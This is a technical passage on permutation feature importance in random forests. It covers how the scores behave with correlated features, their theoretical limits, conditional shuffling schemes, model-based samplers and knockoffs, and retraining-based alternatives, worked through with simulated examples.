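Correlated features scored too high in some of these experiments and too low in others. Knowing what value the score approaches as the number of rows grows helps make sense of this. Statisticians have proved what that value is only for regression forests scored by squared error, so the result is at best a guide for classifiers.

For independent features, the score converges to the value in Ramosaj and Pauly's theorem, which is the average of [m(X) − m(X′)]², where m is the true relationship and X′ is the row X with the feature's value replaced by an independent draw. The limit is the same for correlated features, but it is less clear what that average measures.

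### When effects simply add up

Gregorutti and colleagues worked out this average for additive relationships, where each feature makes its own contribution f(x) and the outcome is the sum of the contributions plus noise. Shuffling feature j changes only its own contribution, so everything else cancels when we subtract m(X′) from m(X). This leaves the difference between two independent draws of fⱼ(xⱼ), and the average square of such a difference is twice the variance:

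limit of feature j's score = 2 × Var[fⱼ(xⱼ)]

A feature's contribution can be nonlinear. Suppose x is normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, is independent of the other features and contributes x². Then x has zero correlation with the outcome, but x² has a variance of 2, so x scores 4.

Correlations between features don't appear in the formula. If children's reading ability depends on age and not on shoe size, the score for shoe size tends to zero, however strongly shoe size correlates with age.

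### Why correlation seems both to raise and to lower importance

Gregorutti and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments and found no consensus on how correlation affects importance. Their formula suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the experimenters held different things fixed.

Take two features with variance 1, a correlation of c and the same coefficient a. Each one's covariance with the outcome, t, is its own effect plus what it picks up from its partner, so t = a + ca. Solving for a gives t/(1 + c), and the score's limit is

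2a² = 2(t/(1 + c))²

An experimenter who varies c can keep either a or t constant:

| Correlation c | Covariance t if a stays at 0.6 | Score | Coefficient a if t stays at 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The score's large-sample limit does not depend on c when the coefficients are fixed. If the features' covariances with the outcome are fixed instead, the limit falls as c rises, because smaller coefficients produce the same covariances when the two features overlap more.

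For a group of p features that all have the same covariance t and correlation c, the limit is 2(t/(1 − c + pc))². If t is 0.7 and c is 0.5, each feature scores 0.44 in a group of two, 0.03 in a group of ten and 0.001 in a group of 62. Gregorutti and colleagues grew forests on simulated data, and the average scores followed this formula both for groups in this size range and for pairs with varying c or t.

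The formula also explains why Gregorutti and colleagues ranked two strongly correlated features below four independent ones. The correlated features had t = 0.7 and c = 0.9, which gives each a limit of 0.27, while the independent features had t = 0.6 and a limit of 0.72. They call the values of t correlations, but the values must be covariances, because correlations that large would imply that the six features explained more than 100% of the outcome's variance.

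Strobl and colleagues instead fixed the coefficients in their twelve-feature design, so the limits of the scores are those given by the true formula, which are low for x₃ and zero for x₄. The forests that gave x₃ and x₄ high scores had therefore not reached these limits. In an additive model with fixed coefficients, correlation changes the scores of finite forests but not their limits.

If two features keep the same covariance with the outcome, a negative correlation between them raises the limit, sometimes greatly. Suppose y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + noise, where the features and the outcome each have a variance of 1 and the features have a correlation of −0.9. Each feature has a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome and alone explains only 4% of its variance, but together they explain 80%. The limit for each is 2 × 2² = 8, eight times the outcome's variance. Uncorrelated features with the same covariance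 would have a limit of 0.08. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that a model needs both features because they tend to vary in opposite directions, so shuffling one greatly increases the model's error.

Real forests may not get near that value. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites evidence that tree-based methods understate the importance of correlated features when the coefficients and the correlations have opposite signs. Such understatement is plausible here because neither feature looks useful on its own when a tree chooses its first split.

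### Splitting the limit into three parts

Bénard and colleagues dropped the assumption that effects add up. They first hold every feature except the shuffled one fixed at some values Z. Let A be the true prediction m(X) for a real row with those values, and let B be the prediction m(X′) after the shuffle. In A, the shuffled feature takes values that occur together with Z, while in B it can take any value in its column.

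Given Z, the two draws are independent, so their average squared difference is the sum of their variances and the squared gap between their means:

E[(A − B)² | Z] = Var(A | Z) + Var(B | Z) + (E[A | Z] − E[B | Z])²

Averaging over all Z gives the limit as a sum of three parts, none of which can be negative:

- **The unique part**, from Var(A | Z), is the variance that the other features can't account for. Divided by the outcome's variance, it is the total Sobol index, the share of the outcome's variance that can no longer be explained when the feature is removed. The index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a system's output.
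- **The marginal part**, from Var(B | Z), is the same calculation for shuffled rows. Divided by the outcome's variance, it is what Bénard and colleagues call the marginal total Sobol index. It can be large even if the other features make this one almost redundant.
- **The shift part**, from the gap between the means, measures how far shuffling moves the average prediction for rows with the same Z. It is zero when the features are independent and grows as they become more dependent. Bénard and colleagues could find no clear interpretation of it as a measure of importance.

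The per-tree score and the test-set score approach the sum of all three parts. The forest-vote score, which in regression uses the trees' average prediction, approaches the unique part plus the shift part. The marginal part disappears because each tree receives its own shuffled value, so averaging over many trees replaces B with its mean, which has no variance.

The per-tree and forest-vote limits can rank features differently only if the features are correlated and also interact. If the features are independent, the shift part is zero and the other two parts are equal, so the per-tree limit is twice the unique part and the forest-vote limit is the unique part. If the relationship is additive, the per-tree limit is twice the marginal part, as in Gregorutti and colleagues' formula, and the forest-vote limit is the marginal part. In both cases, the per-tree limit is twice the forest-vote limit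 for every feature, so the two rank the features identically.

### A correlation of 0.9, worked through

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.9. To find the score's limit for x₁, we hold x₂ fixed.

Among real rows with a given x₂, x₁ has a mean of 0.9x₂ and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Among shuffled rows, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever x₂ is. The unique part is therefore 0.19 and the marginal part is 1. The means differ by 0.9x₂, which has an average square of 0.81, so that is the shift part. The per-tree limit is

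0.19 + 1 + 0.81 = 2

This agrees with the additive formula, which gives twice the variance of x₁. But less than a tenth of the score reflects information found only in x₁. The forest-vote limit is 0.19 + 0.81 = 1, and the proportion there is still under a fifth.

The best model without x₁ would predict 1.9x₂, and its squared error would be only 0.19 higher than with both features. Shuffling x₁ raises the error by more than ten times as much.

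The same calculation for other correlations shows why the total never changes:

| Correlation | Unique part | Marginal part | Shift part | Per-tree limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 |

As x₁ becomes more redundant, the unique part shrinks and the shift part grows by the same amount. This happens in every additive model, so we can't tell from a per-tree score of 2 how redundant the feature is.

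A shuffle that gave each row a value drawn from the distribution of x₁ given its x₂ would remove this problem. A and B would then have the same mean and variance, and the score would be twice the unique part, or 0.38. Borgonovo and colleagues prove this for any model that predicts perfectly, and they used it as the standard for the ten-feature formula.

### What the proof assumes

Bénard and colleagues' theorem rests on several conditions:

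- The outcome is m(X) plus noise, m is continuous, and the noise is independent of the features, averages zero and rarely takes extreme values.
- The features lie between 0 and 1, and every combination of values within those limits can occur. More precisely, the density of the data never falls below some positive constant and never rises above another.
- An idealised tree, grown on unlimited data, eventually has leaves within which m hardly varies.
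- Each tree draws its rows without replacement and leaves out at least a fixed share of them.
- The number of leaves grows with the table, but much more slowly than the number of rows.
- For the forest-vote score, the number of trees also grows without limit. The per-tree result holds for any number of trees.

The second condition, full support, matters most for correlated features. A forest learns m from real rows, but the score depends on its predictions for shuffled rows. If shuffling makes a combination of feature values 1,000 times more common, the forest's errors there count 1,000 times as much towards the score as towards its ordinary error. The proof requires this ratio to have an upper limit, so that the errors on shuffled rows shrink to zero whenever the errors on real rows do. When some combinations are impossible in real rows, the ratio has no limit, and Bénard and colleagues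 acknowledge that the score may then not converge to the stated value.

The limit in the table is 2 for any correlation below 1, but there is no single limit when x₁ and x₂ are identical. In that case, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ fit the data equally well, but shuffling x₁ raises the error of the first by 2 and does not change the error of the second.

The condition on the trees can also fail. It holds for additive relationships but not necessarily for pairs like the two coin flips, which a greedy search can miss. Bénard and colleagues note that a small change to the algorithm fixes this by keeping cuts away from the edges of a node and occasionally forcing a split on a randomly chosen feature.

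Under these conditions, the limit is positive if m depends on a feature and zero if it doesn't. All three parts are zero when m doesn't depend on the feature. When it does, full support guarantees that the unique part is positive, because the other features can never completely determine the feature's value. A positive limit is therefore evidence for claim (c), that the feature holds information no other feature holds, but the size of the limit doesn't show how much of this information there is.

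*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reaches a related result for a wider class of scores based on perturbing a feature. These scores vanish for irrelevant features as long as the fitted model meets a condition called asymptotic relevance.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* points out that, under squared error, a measure of added information tests only whether a feature changes the average outcome, given the other features. A feature that made outcomes more variable without changing their average would score zero.

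### When correlated features also interact

With interactions, correlation can raise the limit even if the coefficients stay fixed. Bénard and colleagues use an example with five normally distributed features of variance 1:

- if x₃ is positive, m = 1.5 × x₁ × x₂
- if x₃ is negative, m = x₄ × x₅

The correlation is 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and 0.6 between x₄ and x₅. All other pairs are independent. (Normal features have no bounds and m jumps where x₃ changes sign, so the example breaks the theorem's own conditions, but the three parts are still easy to calculate.)

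For x₁, the unique part is 0.21, the marginal part is 1.13 and the shift part is 2.73. The total is 1.5² × (1 + 0.9²) = 4.07, and it would be only 2.25 if x₁ and x₂ were independent. The shift part is large because x₁ and x₂ usually have the same sign, so their product is positive on average. After shuffling, the product averages zero for every value of x₂. For pairs like these, the shift part exceeds the other two combined once the correlation is above about 0.71.

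Bénard and colleagues also grew forests of 300 trees on 3,000 rows and repeated this ten times. The table gives their results as shares of the outcome's variance, with the per-tree scores halved to make them comparable.

| Feature | Total Sobol index | Per-tree limit | Per-tree score in the forests | Forest-vote limit | Forest-vote score in the forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
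| x₄, x₅ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.29, 0.28 |

The paper prints forest-vote limits of 0.37 and 1.0 for the last two rows, but its own formula gives 0.27 and 0.93.

Removing x₁ would reduce accuracy less than removing x₄, because x₂ is a better substitute for x₁ than x₅ is for x₄. Both scores imply the opposite, in the limit and in the forests. An analyst who dropped the lowest-ranked feature would therefore drop x₄ or x₅ and lose more accuracy than necessary. Features x₄ and x₅ still score well above zero, so the error is in the ranking, although Bénard and colleagues present this as a case where the score can fail to detect relevant features.

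Correlation alone would rank the more redundant pair higher, even without the larger coefficient on x₁ and x₂. If both coefficients were 1, the per-tree limits would be 1.81 for x₁ and 1.36 for x₄, while the unique parts would be 0.10 and 0.32.

### Why real forests miss these limits

In the same table, x₃ reached about four fifths of its per-tree limit, but x₁ and x₂ reached less than two fifths of theirs. Some shortfall is normal, because the forests explained 82% of the outcome's variance and a perfect model would have explained about 90%. Bénard and colleagues attribute the much larger gap for x₁ and x₂ to extrapolation.

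The product of x₁ and x₂ is positive in 86% of real rows, and usually small when it is negative. Shuffling creates many rows with large negative products, but the trees were trained on hardly any such rows, so their predictions don't fall far enough. In the ten-feature formula, extrapolation instead pushed the scores of correlated features up, so the direction of the error depends on the shape of the true relationship.

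More rows help only slowly, because they mostly land where there are plenty already.

The limits can be a poor guide even when they would rank the features perfectly. Bénard and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with 200 features in five independent groups of 40. Within each group, every pair had a correlation of 0.8. Only one feature from each group affected the outcome:

y = 2x₁ + x₄₁ + x₈₁ + x₁₂₁ + x₁₆₁ + noise

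The outcome here is an additive function of the features, so the score's large-sample limits are easy to find. With the per-tree score halved as before, the limits as shares of the outcome's variance are 0.45 for x₁, 0.11 for the other four informative features and zero for the remaining 195. In a forest of 300 trees, x₁ had a per-tree score of only 0.048. The next seven highest scores, from 0.006 to 0.010, all belonged to uninformative features in the same group as x₁.

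The per-tree score never ranked the five informative features as the top five, and the forest-vote score did so only 33% of the time. The trees evidently used many of x₁'s 39 stand-ins, whose scores would have fallen to zero only in a far larger sample. Bénard and colleagues attribute the forest-vote score's better result to its use of the whole forest's error instead of single trees' errors.

The theorem doesn't give a table size that would be enough. It limits the number of leaves by requiring leaves × (log a)⁹ / a to shrink to zero, where a is the number of rows each tree draws. For any realistic table, (log a)⁹ is larger than a, and it stays larger until a reaches about 25 trillion. The condition describes a trend as a grows, so it can't be checked on a particular forest. It also rules out fully grown trees, where the number of leaves rises in proportion to the number of rows.

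There is also no matching theory of how scores vary around these limits. *A Central Limit Theorem for the permutation importance measure* (2024) proves that a regression forest's scores are approximately normally distributed in large samples. This would justify simple confidence intervals, but the proof assumes that the features are mutually independent.

### What carries over to classification

A classifier's score counts misclassifications, which is a much coarser measure than squared error. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that shuffling an input therefore affects the score only if it changes the predicted class.

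Suppose a yes/no feature splits pupils into equal halves, and the probability of being able to read is 0.9 in one half and 0.6 in the other. The best classifier predicts "can read" for everyone. Shuffling the feature changes none of these predictions, so the feature scores zero even though it is associated with reading ability. The guarantee that only irrelevant features have a limit of zero therefore doesn't carry over to classification error.

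This example shows that the rise in classification error can differ from the rise in the squared error of the predicted probabilities, although Gregorutti and colleagues equate the two. The squared error rises by 0.045 because half of the pupils receive a probability that is wrong by 0.3.

The per-tree score also depends on the depth of the trees. If a tree keeps splitting on useless features until each leaf holds a single training pupil, it predicts that pupil's label for anyone who reaches the leaf. Its error is 33% before the shuffle and 37.5% after it, so the per-tree score is 0.045, the same as the rise in squared error. A large forest of such trees would still vote "can read" for everyone, so its forest-vote score would be about zero.

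This match is expected because, when a tree predicts 0 or 1, its squared error is 1 if the class is wrong and 0 if it is right. For fully grown trees and independent features, the per-tree score should therefore be close to the regression limit, with the probability of the class in place of m. With correlated features, the match can fail because shuffling may move rows more often into regions where the outcome is uncertain.

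This argument is informal. Bénard and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a regression forest grown on 0/1 outcomes either, because the noise in such outcomes depends on the features. The noise is largest where the probability of a 1 is 0.5 and disappears where that probability is 0 or 1.

Gregorutti and colleagues did find one version of the score for classification that has a simple formula. It measures how much shuffling a feature changes the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. If the features' contributions to the log-odds add up, this score is again twice the variance of the feature's own contribution. But they consider it less relevant to classification because it counts changes that don't alter the predicted class. They also could not easily express it in terms of the correlations between features.

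## Shuffling a feature only among similar rows

A free shuffle takes the new value from anywhere in the column, so it can give a five-year-old a size 36 shoe. Conditional permutation uses the same trained forest but takes the new value only from rows that are similar in the other features. Six-year-olds swap shoe sizes with other six-year-olds, so shoe size stays correlated with age, and the shuffle breaks only its connection with reading among children of the same age.

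Strobl and colleagues introduced this for random forests in 2008, in the paper with the twelve-feature simulation. If Y is the outcome, X the feature and Z all the other features, a conditional shuffle makes no difference when

P(Y, X | Z) = P(Y | Z) × P(X | Z)

This means that X adds no information about the outcome once we know Z, which is the opposite of claim (c). When the equation holds, the shuffled rows have the same distribution as real ones, so the expected score on new rows is zero for any model, however badly it extrapolates. A score clearly above zero is therefore evidence that the feature holds information the others lack, and that this forest uses it. A score near zero is weaker evidence that the feature adds no information, because the forest may have failed to learn from it.

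Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, give the example of clean hospital floors, which are associated with correct assessments of fetal health only because well-run hospitals also have well-trained staff. Floor cleanliness can score high when shuffled freely, but should lose that high score when shuffled only among hospitals with similar staff. Boulesteix and colleagues, who include Strobl, call the score from free shuffling "not outright wrong", since importance has more than one meaning, but they think it may surprise people who are used to regression coefficients. They also admit that the name "conditional" is potentially misleading, because the method is unrelated to interactions between features or to the "conditional inference trees" that cforest grows.

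### Cells made from a tree's own splits

In a table with several continuous features, hardly any two rows are alike in all of them. Strobl and colleagues get around this by using the split points that each tree has already chosen. For one tree and one feature, the method works as follows:

1. Run the tree's OOB rows through it and count the errors.
2. Choose the conditioning features, for example those whose correlation with the feature is at least 0.2.
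3. Find every value at which the tree splits on a conditioning feature, and cut the whole table at each of these values. The cuts divide the rows into cells.
4. Shuffle the feature among the OOB rows within each cell.
5. Count the errors again, subtract the first count and divide by the number of OOB rows.

The forest's score is the average over trees, as before. Within a tree, a split applies only to the rows in its own branch. Extending each cut across the whole table is easier to compute but produces more and smaller cells.

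The school's example tree splits on age at 7 and, for younger pupils, on shoe size at 29. To score shoe size, we cut the table at age 7, so the four six-year-olds swap sizes only with each other. Two of the four sizes are below 29, so each of these pupils has an even chance of being predicted "yes". The average number of errors rises from two to three, which gives a score of 0.125, compared with 0.19 under free shuffling.

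To score age, we split the pupils into two groups at size 29 and shuffle ages only within each group. Age matters only for pupils A and B, who are both 6, so swapping their ages changes nothing. Age therefore scores zero, compared with 0.125 under free shuffling.

Small cells lower the importance score. A random shuffle leaves, on average, one row per cell with its own value, however many rows the cell contains. If 57 OOB rows fall into 20 cells, about a third of them don't change, which lowers the score by roughly a third. Strobl and colleagues argue that conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory, and they saw no serious trouble from small cells in their simulations. But a row alone in its cell can never change, so a very fine grid pushes every score towards zero.

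Cells can also be too coarse. If a tree splits on shoe size but never on age, it provides no cut points for age, so the method doesn't hold age fixed at all in that tree. Zhu and Apley add that when a feature is correlated with many others, the cells have to be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within them may still require substantial extrapolation.

### The twelve features again

Four of the twelve features in the simulation have correlations of 0.9 with one another. An ideal conditional shuffle would redraw x₁ from its distribution given the other features. Since x₂, x₃ and x₄ together explain about 87% of the variance of x₁, the shuffle would vary only the remaining 0.132. If the model were the true formula, x₁ would score 2 × 5² × 0.132, or 6.6.

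| Feature | Coefficient | Free shuffle, true formula | Ideal conditional shuffle, true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 5 | 50 | 6.6 |
| x₃ | 2 | 8 | 1.1 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅, x₆ | −5 | 50 | 50 |
| x₇ | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| x₈ to x₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strobl and colleagues ran the method on 500 simulated tables, conditioning on every feature with a correlation of at least 0.2. The scores of x₁ and x₂ nearly matched those of x₅ and x₆, and x₃ and x₄ scored much lower than under free shuffling. The scores also varied less from table to table. But x₃ and x₄ still scored higher than x₇ and x₈, especially when mtry was small. Strobl and colleagues attribute this to trees using the uncorrelated features less often and lower down. Another likely reason is that with a small mtry, more trees contain x₄ without its partners, and in those trees it is shuffled freely.

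By the conditional standard, x₁ should score about an eighth as much as x₅, so their near tie is not a success, though the paper treats it as one because their coefficients are the same size. The grid was probably too coarse to preserve all of the correlation, which happened to bring the scores close to the pattern of the coefficients.

The rerun by Nicodemus and colleagues fits this explanation. They grew larger trees, which have more split points and so finer grids. At mtry values of 3 and 8, x₅ and x₆ now scored higher than x₁ and x₂, though their scores varied a lot. Nicodemus and colleagues describe the uncorrelated features' scores as inflated, but the change moves the scores toward those in the last column. At an mtry of 1, the pattern was much like that of free shuffling. When every coefficient was zero, correlation made almost no difference to the conditional scores.

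The method was also too slow for Nicodemus and colleagues to run on their full tables, so they used 500 of the 2,000 rows and 500 trees instead of 5,000.

### Which peptides bind

Strobl and colleagues also tried the method on 310 peptides, short chains of amino acids, to predict whether each binds to a target. The table has 104 features, 13 chemical properties at each of eight positions. They grew 1,000 trees with mtry set to 104, which is plain bagging.

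The few highest-scoring features stood out under both kinds of shuffle. The order changed just below them:

| Feature | Rank with free shuffling | Rank with conditional shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| h2y8 (a property of position 8) | 8 | 9 |
| flex8 (flexibility at position 8) | 9 | 8 |
| pol3 (polarity at position 3) | 11 | 7 |

The scores of h2y8 and flex8 fell because both are correlated with influential features. For example, h2y8 is highly correlated with polarity at position 8, which itself scored well. The score of pol3 hardly changed because it is correlated only with features that have little influence. Strobl and colleagues conclude that pol3 "is really more important" than the other two. Their explanation for the change is convincing, but nobody knows the right order, and a shift of a few places in the middle of one forest's ranking is weak evidence. The example does show that the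 ranking depends on the kind of shuffle even in plain bagging, where all the correlated features are available at every split.

### How similar is similar enough?

The analyst has to decide which features to hold fixed. Strobl and colleagues call conditioning on all of them overcautious. They suggest holding fixed only those that meet a minimum correlation with the shuffled feature. Alternatively, they suggest selecting features by the p-value from a test of association, which works for features of any type, or letting the analyst choose.

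In *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (2020), Debeer and Strobl made the method faster and more stable, and treated the threshold as adjustable. With a lenient threshold, many features are held fixed and the score is close to what claim (c) requires. Fewer are held fixed as the threshold gets stricter, and if no feature passes, the conditional score equals the free score. Two analysts with the same forest can therefore report different conditional scores, so a report should state the threshold.

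Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023) object in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* that a threshold based on p-values may depend on the number of rows. A correlation of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.32 in a table of 100 rows and about 0.002 in a table of 1,000. With a 5% cut-off, the method would hold the correlated feature fixed in the large table but not in the small one, although the correlation is equally strong in both.

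### Drawing the new value from a model

Other methods dispense with cells and use a second model to generate plausible values. These methods work with any classifier, not only with trees.

Residual shuffling predicts the feature from all the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. If a pupil's predicted shoe size is 29 and the shuffle gives that pupil another child's error of +1, the new size is 30. *Disentangled Feature Importance* states that this method assumes the errors are independent of the other features. That assumption holds if all the features are jointly normal, but it is restrictive otherwise. If shoe sizes vary more among eleven-year-olds than among five-year-olds, a five-year-old may get an eleven-year-old's error of +4.

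The new values can also fall outside the feature's range. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two features that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Most of the new points lie close to the real ones, but some have values below 0 or above 1. Their version, published in 2026, replaces each value with the normal score of the same rank, shuffles the residuals, and converts the results back to the original scale, so the new values stay within the observed range. If a Gaussian copula describes how the features vary together, the new rows provably have the same distribution as the real ones.

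A second version uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features made without using the outcome. Swapping a feature with its knockoff, if the knockoff is valid, does not change the joint distribution of the features and their copies. In the ten-feature experiment with a correlation of 0.9, both versions came close to the correct conditional scores for the linear model and the neural network, but the random forest's scores were more variable.

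The residual and knockoff versions disagreed badly on the Boston Housing regression. For the feature measuring land zoned for large plots, the residual version gave a score of 0.72 and the knockoff version gave 54, compared with about 220 from free shuffling. The residual and knockoff scores should be similar if the Gaussian copula describes these features well. It probably doesn't, because most areas have no such land, and re-ranking can't make a column of mostly zeros normally distributed.

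*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that offers several ways to generate the values. The table compares these with the methods above.

| Method | Where the new value comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of split points | Another row in the same cell | Rows in a cell are alike in the conditioning features |
| Residual shuffling | The predicted value plus another row's error | Errors are independent of the other features |
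| Residual shuffling on normal scores | The same, converted back by rank | A Gaussian copula describes the features |
| Gaussian sampler | A random draw from a fitted distribution | The features are jointly normal |
| Conditional inference trees | Rows in the same leaf of a tree that predicts the feature | Rows in a leaf are alike |
| Adversarial random forest | A draw from a forest trained to tell real rows from synthetic ones | Features are independent within a leaf |
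| Knockoffs | A synthetic copy of the feature | The copy can change places with the original |

The Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only numbers. The two tree-based samplers also accept categories, though the adversarial forest needs more time and memory. The package lets the analyst choose which features to hold fixed, so the school could hold only age fixed and ask what shoe size adds to it.

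In the package's main example, y = 2x₁ + x₃ + noise, with 5,000 rows and four features. x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Burk and colleagues trained random forests and scored them on held-out rows:

| Feature | Free shuffle | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x₂ | 0.152 | 0.0036 |
| x₃ | 1.82 | 1.87 |

The score of x₂ fell by 98% and no longer differed significantly from zero (p = 0.11, corrected for testing four features). The score of x₁ also fell by more than half, because x₂ partly determines what values x₁ can take. In the true formula, x₁ would score 8 with free shuffling and 8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 2.88 with ideal conditional shuffling.

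If a sampler uses the wrong correlation, the score will be wrong. In the true formula, a sampler using a correlation of 0.5 would give x₁ a score of 4.8, because x₁ would vary too freely. Using 0.95 instead would give a score of 1.92.

With real data, nobody knows the correct value, but disagreement between programs can be a warning. Burk and colleagues compared their package with fippy, a Python package, on the bike rental data, using a Gaussian sampler in both. The free scores agreed closely, but the conditional scores for the year and for working days differed. Burk and colleagues think the likely cause is a small difference between the samplers, combined with the use of a normal distribution for categories coded as whole numbers. A normal distribution can produce fractional values for these categories, such as 0.4 for the working-day variable.

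### Donor kidneys

Wies and colleagues used residuals to study about 60,000 kidney transplants in the United States. A random survival forest predicted the time until death, graft failure or rejection. Its features were an index of donor quality and 28 characteristics of the recipient and the procedure.

Donor quality had the second highest permutation importance, 0.0087, behind a score for the recipient's expected survival. But American allocation rules tend to give better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis, so donor quality might have ranked high partly because it is a proxy for the recipient's age and health.

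Wies and colleagues predicted donor quality from the other 28 features, replaced it with the prediction errors and grew a new forest. The score of donor quality fell substantially, and the scores of expected survival, age and diabetes rose, but donor quality remained second. They repeated the procedure on random subsamples of the patients and found that the fall was larger than chance would explain and that the remaining score was above zero (p < 0.001 for each).

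This is good evidence for claim (c), that donor quality contains information the other 28 features lack. It is weaker evidence about the original forest, since the second score comes from a new forest trained without the original index. Wies and colleagues also warn that the method can't identify causes.

The result depends on how well the model in the first step predicts donor quality. If that model overfits, the errors are too small and the score is too low. If it underfits, the errors still contain information from the other features, and the score is too high. Wies and colleagues suggest computing the errors only on held-out rows, but had not yet tried it. They tested the method on simulated regression tables, with a simple linear model for the first step. When the feature had no information of its own, the test wrongly detected some in 2–3% of tables. When the feature had a little information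 of its own, the test detected it in 24% of tables with 500 rows and 94% of tables with 5,000.

### When two features are nearly identical

If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the model multiplies one of them by β, that feature's ideal conditional score is

2β²(1 − ρ²)

As the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂ approaches 1, both features' scores approach zero, however large their coefficients are. Zhu and Apley consider this a fundamental flaw. If x₁ and x₂ both have a coefficient of 1 and an independent feature has a coefficient of 0.5, the independent feature ranks above both once ρ exceeds 0.87.

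This can happen even when the features aren't copies. *Disentangled Feature Importance* gives an example in which one feature is the square of the other. If the outcome depends only on the square, both features have a conditional score of zero, because the original value determines the square and adds nothing once the square is known. In the school's table, a forest could base every prediction on age and date of birth, yet a perfect conditional shuffle would give each a score of zero, so an analyst checking which inputs the forest relies on would miss both.

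*Disentangled Feature Importance* accepts that conditional scores suit someone choosing which features to collect or keep, because a feature that repeats another is redundant for that purpose. This supports using the score as evidence about claim (c), but a zero is still no evidence against claim (b), that the model's accuracy depends on the feature. Shuffling the feature together with the one it repeats would reveal that dependence.

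Zhu and Apley proposed a different score in 2025, based on accumulated local effects. It moves each row only a short distance:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, move the feature from the bottom of its interval to the top, leave the other features alone and record how much the prediction changes.
3. Join one change from each interval into a path, which traces how the prediction moves across the whole range. Repeat this until every change belongs to a path.
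4. Take the variance of the paths as the score.

Because each step is short, the model never has to predict far from real rows. In a linear model, the score is β² times the feature's variance, whatever the correlation. Zhu and Apley tested the method on neural networks trained on 200 rows, with two almost identical features that should have scored about the same. The most unequal pair of scores in 100 repetitions was 0.20 and 0.38, compared with 0.20 and 0.93 under free shuffling.

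The method is harder to apply to forests because their predictions change in jumps. One version sorts the changes in each interval by size, putting the smallest in one path and the largest in another. Random jumps then add up, which can inflate the score. A second version joins rows that have similar values for the other features, which reduces some of the noise.

In the ten-feature experiment, Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler scores based on local effects. One ranked the features wrongly, and the other gave the correlated pair the same importance as the independent features with equal coefficients. Both scores depended on the choice of intervals.

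Scores of this kind are computed from the model and the features, without the outcomes. They are therefore evidence for claim (a), that the output changes with the feature. They would be just as high if the feature made the predictions worse.

*Disentangled Feature Importance*, also first published in 2025, proposes scores that reflect the trained model even less directly. It converts the features into new ones that are independent of each other, scores those, and then credits each original feature according to how strongly it varies with each new one. If two identical features with variance 1 have coefficients β₁ and β₂ in a linear formula, each scores (β₁ + β₂)². With coefficients of 3 and 0, both score 9, even though the formula doesn't use the second feature.

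The unused feature gets less credit when the correlation is weaker. For jointly normal features and a linear relationship, the method gives the same result as an older way of dividing the explained variance. If the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with it, x₁ gets 68% of the credit and x₂ gets 32%. The paper presents this as intended, because x₂ does carry the signal, and warns that a high score doesn't make a feature indispensable. But the score describes the relationship in the population, not one trained forest, so an analyst can't use it to determine which of the two features the forest uses.

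## Removing features, one at a time or in groups

Training a forest on Breiman's congressional data without vote 4 would show whether the other 15 votes can replace it. The rise in error compared with the full forest is the refit importance of vote 4. Both forests predict only for real rows, which avoids permutation's extrapolation problem.

### Two ways to retrain

An analyst can remove a feature by deleting its column or shuffling it in the training data, then retraining the classifier. Hooker and Mentch describe both methods and consider shuffling the better statistical comparison because it turns the feature into noise but keeps the number of columns the same.

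In a forest, the two versions can give different results because the noise column can still be chosen for splits. With two features and an mtry of 1, about half the nodes would have to split on noise, so the forest would do worse than one grown without the column. With 60 features and an mtry of 8, the noise column is rarely the best candidate and does little harm.

As before, the errors should come from OOB rows or a test set, not from the training rows.

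### How the scores are related in linear models

For linear models fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch worked out how these scores relate to shuffling. β is the feature's coefficient, and the feature's leftover variance is the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas to x₁ in y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where both features have a variance of 1.

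| Method | Rise in squared error | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle freely, keep the model | 2β² × full variance | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffle among similar rows, keep the model | 2β² × leftover variance | 2 | 0.38 |
| Retrain, with the feature deleted or shuffled | β² × leftover variance | 1 | 0.19 |

Conditional shuffling gives each feature twice the importance that retraining does, so the two methods rank features identically. A model retrained without x₁ in effect replaces it with the best guess from x₂, which differs from the true value by one random deviation. Conditional shuffling adds a second deviation because it takes the value of x₁ from another row.

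Hooker and Mentch also apply the factor of 2 to the version that shuffles and retrains. This looks like a mistake, because least squares gives the shuffled column a coefficient close to zero, so the retrained model predicts almost exactly what it would without the column.

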